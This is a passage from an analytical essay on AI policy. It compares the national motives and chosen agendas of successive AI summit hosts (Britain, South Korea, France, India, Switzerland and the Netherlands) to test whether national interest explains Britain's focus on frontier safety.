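Under Labour, national interest drew Britain only partly away from safety. It led ministers to avoid binding rules, which companies might have disliked, and to favour data centres, but they kept testing AI models. A voluntary testing body places little burden on companies, and by 2025 Britain had one that few countries could match. Closing it would have meant losing early knowledge of new models, specialists whom the civil service finds very hard to recruit, and a reason for other governments to consult Britain.

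Britain also had some financial interest in AI safety. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a British industry for checking AI systems that has created 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, and they attribute its growth partly to the institute and the summit. Because those figures come from a government study of November 2024, only a year after Bletchley, much of the industry probably existed before the summit.

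Once ministers had an institute, they had selfish reasons to care about frontier safety that their predecessors in 2018 and 2021 lacked. But an institute also keeps worried experts close to ministers. In September 2026 the government made Jade Leung the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung had previously worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and at OpenAI. When the institute's staff warn a prime minister about loss of control and he acts, safety concerns have influenced policy, even though the warning comes from inside the state and the resulting summit serves Britain's standing.

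None of this shows what Sunak wanted in 2023, because a government can benefit from a policy it adopted for other reasons. Sunak did say before the summit that leading on safe AI would bring jobs and investment, so he hoped for some economic benefit. But he could not have known that a British testing body would later examine models capable of attacking software on their own, or that an American president would care who saw them first. American policy also shifted from cooperation under Biden to suspicion of the word "safety" under Trump, so some of what Labour did after 2024 may reflect pressure from Washington more than Britain's view of its own interest.

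## What later hosts with similar motives chose

After Britain, South Korea hosted the summit in May 2024, France in February 2025 and India in February 2026, and Switzerland is due to host in June 2027. Their governments also wanted influence and investment. If those motives alone lead a host to focus on frontier safety, at least one of these governments should have chosen that focus without British help.

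### Seoul, with Britain as co-host

Of the later summits, the second stayed closest to the first. South Korea and Britain hosted it together on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a statement on advancing safety, innovation and inclusivity. Sixteen companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks from their frontier models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, thought Seoul had advanced Bletchley's aims (*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by RUSI, a British defence think tank). Bengio's panel presented an interim version of its report in Seoul, and more companies brought safety frameworks.

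South Korea shared some of Britain's motives. Its science minister, Lee Jong-ho, said the country would open its own AI safety institute and work more closely with others on international standards, which suggests he wanted a say in making the rules. South Korea also had companies to promote, and the heads of Samsung and the internet company Naver took part. Ministers discussed low-power chips for AI, a natural interest for a major chipmaking country.

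But Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit and had good reason to keep the subject it had chosen six months earlier, so the summit is poor evidence of what Korean ministers would have picked on their own.

### Two speeches in June 2023

France is the best comparison. It is about as large and rich as Britain, has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and competes with Britain to be Europe's leading country in AI.

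Britain and France were already responding differently to AI before either had held a summit. President Emmanuel Macron spoke at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, on 14 June 2023, two days after Sunak's London Tech Week speech and two weeks after the extinction statement. Fortune (2023) noted that American AI leaders were warning that the technology might destroy humanity, but Macron urged French start-ups to catch up with their American and Chinese rivals and promised to "invest like crazy". He offered €500 million for five to ten AI research and training centres, according to the French government's *France 2030* (2023). Sunak's main funding commitment that week was £100 million for safety research.

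Arthur Mensch, a founder of the French AI company Mistral, shared the stage with Macron. Mistral was four weeks old and had just raised $113 million. In an exchange published by the French Tech Journal, Mensch said that some regulation was necessary but that the European Parliament's plans might well hamper innovation. He asked how France and Europe would help European champions emerge.

Sunak and Macron both spoke to technology companies in the same week, after the public warnings of May 2023. Sunak told his audience that leading on AI meant leading on safety, while Macron talked about investment. Both speeches were about national policy, and Macron wasn't choosing the subject of a summit, but they show that an ambitious European leader could hear those warnings and carry on much as before.

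### What France wanted from its summit

By February 2025 the French government had all four of the motives people attribute to Britain. It wanted to convene other countries, and the French Foreign Ministry promised in *AI Action Summit* (2025) that Paris would become "the artificial intelligence (AI) capital of the world" for two days. Officials pointed out in the summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* that France was one of only seven countries taking part in all the major international AI initiatives, while 119 countries took part in none.

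The French were much franker than the British about wanting business. At the end of the first day, Macron told investors that they had to choose Europe and France for AI, and that "this is exactly what this summit is about" (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2025). He advertised French engineers, 35 sites for data centres and plenty of nuclear electricity. In *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), Business France, the state's investment agency, said the summit's main aim was to promote innovation and stimulate growth.

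Macron was also personally involved. He wrote the editorial in the press kit, invited leaders and AI executives to dinner at the Élysée Palace, and publicised the event with AI-generated videos of himself. The constitution barred him from standing again in 2027, so he had as much reason as Sunak to think about his legacy.

France also wanted to position itself between the United States and China, though this motive was less obvious. Macron said France would work with American companies, China and India "whatever the geopolitics will be". JD Vance, the American vice-president, and Zhang Guoqing, a Chinese vice premier, both gave speeches.

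### The Paris agenda and its results

France had similar motives but held a very different summit. Its programme had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. More than 1,000 people from about 100 countries attended, compared with about 150 people at Bletchley.

The largest results were financial. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in France and argued that this matched recent American announcements, relative to the size of the two countries. Ursula von der Leyen launched a €200 billion European programme. France also announced a foundation called Current AI, with $400 million for shared data and open-source tools.

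Fifty-eight countries, including China and India but not the United States or Britain, signed the summit's statement, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The signatories called for open, inclusive and ethical AI and warned against letting a few companies dominate the market.

Frontier safety came under the theme of trust in AI. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* described this theme as continuing the discussions at Bletchley and Seoul, but no longer as the "central pillar". Officials had planned sessions on cybersecurity, malicious use and the companies' existing safety promises, and had also put false information and discrimination under the same theme.

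Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was there, thought the organisers had cut risk out rather than just given it a lower priority. Presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks were held in hotels around the city, and Bengio's full report, by then published, was discussed in a back room. The opening speaker told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Ó hÉigeartaigh cared about the subject and was disappointed, so he may have drawn the contrast too sharply. But the *AI Action Summit Report* from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, also described Bengio's report as "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that preferred "tools not rules".

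### Where France differed from Britain

Similar motives need not point to the same subject if the countries' circumstances differ, and France differed from Britain in at least three ways.

France belonged to the EU, so its ministers had a vote on European rules and France was bound by them. Macron used the Paris summit to press for simpler rules, and called it a "wake-up call for our European strategy". The EU's AI Act already placed duties on makers of the most capable models, so a safety summit would have added less for France than for Britain. France also had its neighbours' support, as every member state had voted to endorse the summit's statement four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

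France also had Mistral, which investors valued at more than $1 billion by December 2023, according to DW. A British minister trying to please Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would have found their heads asking for talks on severe risks, while a French minister would have heard from Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, that Europe needed champions and should be careful about regulation.

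The third difference was French support for the open release of models. Mistral released models openly, and officials also boasted of Hugging Face, a company that distributes them. In the text released by the Prime Minister of Canada, the Paris signatories promised to focus on "open AI models". Some people worried about catastrophic risk want to restrict open release of the most capable models, because a developer can't take a model back once others have copied it. A frontier-safety summit might therefore have cast doubt on one of France's main selling points.

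Defenders of the national-interest explanation can say that these differences arose because both governments served their own AI companies, and the companies wanted different things. But if Britain chose frontier safety because Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were worried about it and Sunak wanted them in London, then concern about safety still influenced the choice.

### Delhi and Geneva

India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, opened its own on 16 February 2026. It was the first developing country to host one. Prime Minister Narendra Modi had called in Paris for everyone to have access to AI, especially in poorer countries, and his government organised the Delhi summit around "People, Planet and Progress". One of the summit's seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI. The others covered economic growth, access to AI resources, social inclusion, skills, science, and resilience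 and efficiency.

The Indian government clearly wanted to promote its AI industry. More than 300 exhibitors from 30 countries took part, the Indian company Sarvam AI launched new models, and ministers said they would add 20,000 specialised processors to the 38,000 the state already offered developers. Microsoft said it was on course to invest $50 billion by 2030 to bring AI to lower-income countries. Modi also wanted prestige, and more than 20 heads of state and government came.

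Sunak seemed untroubled by the change of subject. In his Delhi speech, transcribed by Digital Watch, he thanked South Korea, France and India for having "taken up the baton" and said the real race was for "everyday AI" rather than artificial general intelligence. However, he was speaking as a guest and was unlikely to criticise his hosts' agenda.

The Swiss Federal Council said in *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) that it wanted to help shape the debate on governing AI, strengthen the country's position as a centre of research and innovation, and draw attention to international law and fundamental rights. Swissinfo reported that President Guy Parmelin called Geneva "the epicentre of multilateralism", and a Swiss diplomat told reporters that the name "Geneva AI Summit" reflected the country's neutrality (ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the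 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026)). A leader's prestige matters less as a motive here, because the Swiss presidency passes to a different minister every year.

The theme of the 2027 Geneva summit will be "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Swiss government has two priorities, prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, and has left room for developments in the field. It expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs, according to the Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

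In July 2026 Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, listed the threats as arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions (La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026)). He was speaking for about 40 countries that work together on internet freedom, so the list may not be purely Swiss. An official preparatory event in November, announced in C4DT's *AI Sovereignty*, was about how smaller countries can avoid depending on American and Chinese AI. Swiss ministers did not start from frontier safety, though it could still become prominent in Geneva, particularly now that Burnham wants human control of AI at the top of the G20's agenda.

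Switzerland is a far more natural go-between than Britain, but it chose to focus on innovation and trust. That choice fits poorly with the argument that a go-between would choose loss of control over AI as common ground.

### Similar motives, different subjects

The table compares the hosts and adds a Dutch summit held before Bletchley. The strength ratings are rough judgements based on what each government said and did.

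| Host | Convening role | AI industry | Leader's prestige | Place between the powers | Main subject | Place of frontier safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, February 2023 | Strong | Weak | Weak | Moderate | Military AI | Very little |
| Britain, November 2023 | Strong | Strong | Strong | Moderate, perhaps late | Frontier safety | The main subject |
| South Korea, May 2024 | Moderate | Moderate | Unclear | Weak | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | A large part of one of three aims |
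| France, February 2025 | Strong | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Investment and AI in the public interest | Part of one of five themes |
| India, February 2026 | Strong | Strong | Strong | Unclear | Development and everyday use | Part of one of seven working groups |
| Switzerland, June 2027 | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Strong | Innovation and trust | Part of one of two priorities; not yet settled |

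At first sight, this counts against the claim that national interest was enough. France and India had at least three of Britain's motives, but neither made frontier safety the main subject of its summit. The one later host that kept it prominent co-hosted its summit with Britain. Something other than the four motives seems to have led Britain to focus on frontier safety in 2023, and the warnings from researchers and company heads are an obvious candidate.

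There are several other ways to produce the same pattern, however, and some of them need no safety influence at all.

### The subject was already taken

A host that wants to stand out has little reason to repeat its predecessor's summit. Britain held the first summit on frontier safety, so France could only have held the third. If British ministers chose the subject because no other government had claimed it, the same reasoning would have led French ministers to choose a different one. On this account, the later summits are what we would expect if national interest had been enough to produce the Bletchley summit.

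This objection is serious, but it explains the French choice less well than it seems to. Macron was already putting investment first in June 2023, a week after Britain announced its summit. A host can also be different without treating its predecessor's subject as science fiction. France could have kept a full day for frontier safety and still held an original summit.

The Dutch summit avoids the problem because it took place before anyone had held a summit on frontier safety. In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, the Netherlands and its co-host, South Korea, held a meeting in The Hague on the responsible use of AI in the military. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action that was not legally binding.

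The Dutch government had a convening motive much like Britain's. It chose military AI, a subject no summit had covered, since years of UN talks had dealt mainly with autonomous weapons. The subject also suited The Hague, which is known for its international courts. This choice supports the idea that a medium-sized country looks for unclaimed subjects, but it also shows that frontier safety was not the only one available. China's endorsement weakens the argument that military AI was too sensitive for a meeting that included both the United States and China.

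But the Dutch case is also a flawed comparison. France hosted too late to be first, whereas the Dutch summit took place a month before the letter calling for a pause and three months before the extinction statement. Few governments would have recognised frontier safety as a subject for diplomacy at that point, so the Netherlands probably did not think of it.

### American policy and borrowed ideas

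The US position on AI safety changed sharply between the Bletchley and Paris summits. Vance told the Paris summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times reported that the Americans insisted the statement leave out existential risk, the environmental effects of AI and the UN. A host that wanted the Americans to sign therefore had good reason to say little about catastrophic risks.

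Trump's election cannot have been the main reason for France's choice, because he did not win until November 2024 and French officials had already broadened the subject by then. The name "AI Action Summit" was in use by that summer, when the Paris Peace Forum's *Rules and Regulations of the Call for AI Projects* (2024) directed applicants to the official page. Working groups on the five themes were also meeting by then. Singh and Verdier, who chaired one of them, wrote in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that their group of 29 states and various organisations had met for seven months. Trump's victory may still have hardened the tone in Paris and influenced the wording of the summit's statement.

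American policy better explains Delhi. By 2026 the US government did not support even the second edition of Bengio's report. India would probably have preferred to focus on development anyway, but the US position gave it another reason to avoid a quarrel about safety.

The later hosts also influenced one another. India helped run the Paris summit before hosting its own, and the Swiss government planned from the start to work with India. Rösti had attended both Bletchley and Paris. French officials may also have learned from Bletchley's critics, since they made inclusiveness their "watchword" and consulted 800 companies and civil society groups. France, India and Switzerland therefore amount to perhaps one and a half separate tests, not three.

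### Whether the pattern needs safety influence

Nearly all of these choices fit one national-interest account, in which each host chose the subject where it had an advantage. The Netherlands had its courts, France its open models and nuclear power, India its standing among developing countries and Switzerland its neutrality. Britain had Google DeepMind, respected security agencies, American trust and an unusual number of researchers who studied extreme risks. On this account, Sunak only had to recognise Britain's advantages, and no one had to change his mind.

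This account is better than the claim that ambition naturally leads to a focus on frontier safety, and it can explain why France and Britain differed. The problem with it is that two of Britain's advantages were the researchers and the worried company heads. Without them, Britain would have been much better placed to hold a summit on cyberattacks and weapons than one on loss of control.

The comparison also weakens the safety-influence explanation. French leaders heard the same public warnings, and by 2025 the people giving them were better organised than in 2023. Ó hÉigeartaigh admits that safety researchers came to Paris expecting the organisers to respect what Bletchley had begun, and that "they were wrong". If warnings were enough to persuade an ambitious government, they should have persuaded Macron's. They seem to have worked only where a leader was ready to listen, or where the companies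 he wanted to attract were giving them. The comparison therefore fits better with an explanation in which the warnings and British circumstances both mattered than with one in which the warnings would have persuaded almost anyone.

All this should change an estimate only a little, as another example with invented figures shows. The starting point is again an even split between a 20% and a 40% chance that national interest alone would produce a frontier-safety summit. If we count only France and the Netherlands, and halve both chances because one host came too late and the other too early, the probability that both would choose another subject is 81% on the lower figure (0.9 × 0.9) and 64% on the higher one (0.8 × 0.8). The average then falls from 30% to 29%, or to 27% without the halving.

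The later summits count for more against the view that British ambition made frontier safety the likely choice. Halving the 60% figure from the first calculation to 30% for each later host gives a 49% probability that both would choose something else. Halving the 20% figure in the same way gives 81%, which makes the hosts' actual choices about 1.7 times as likely.
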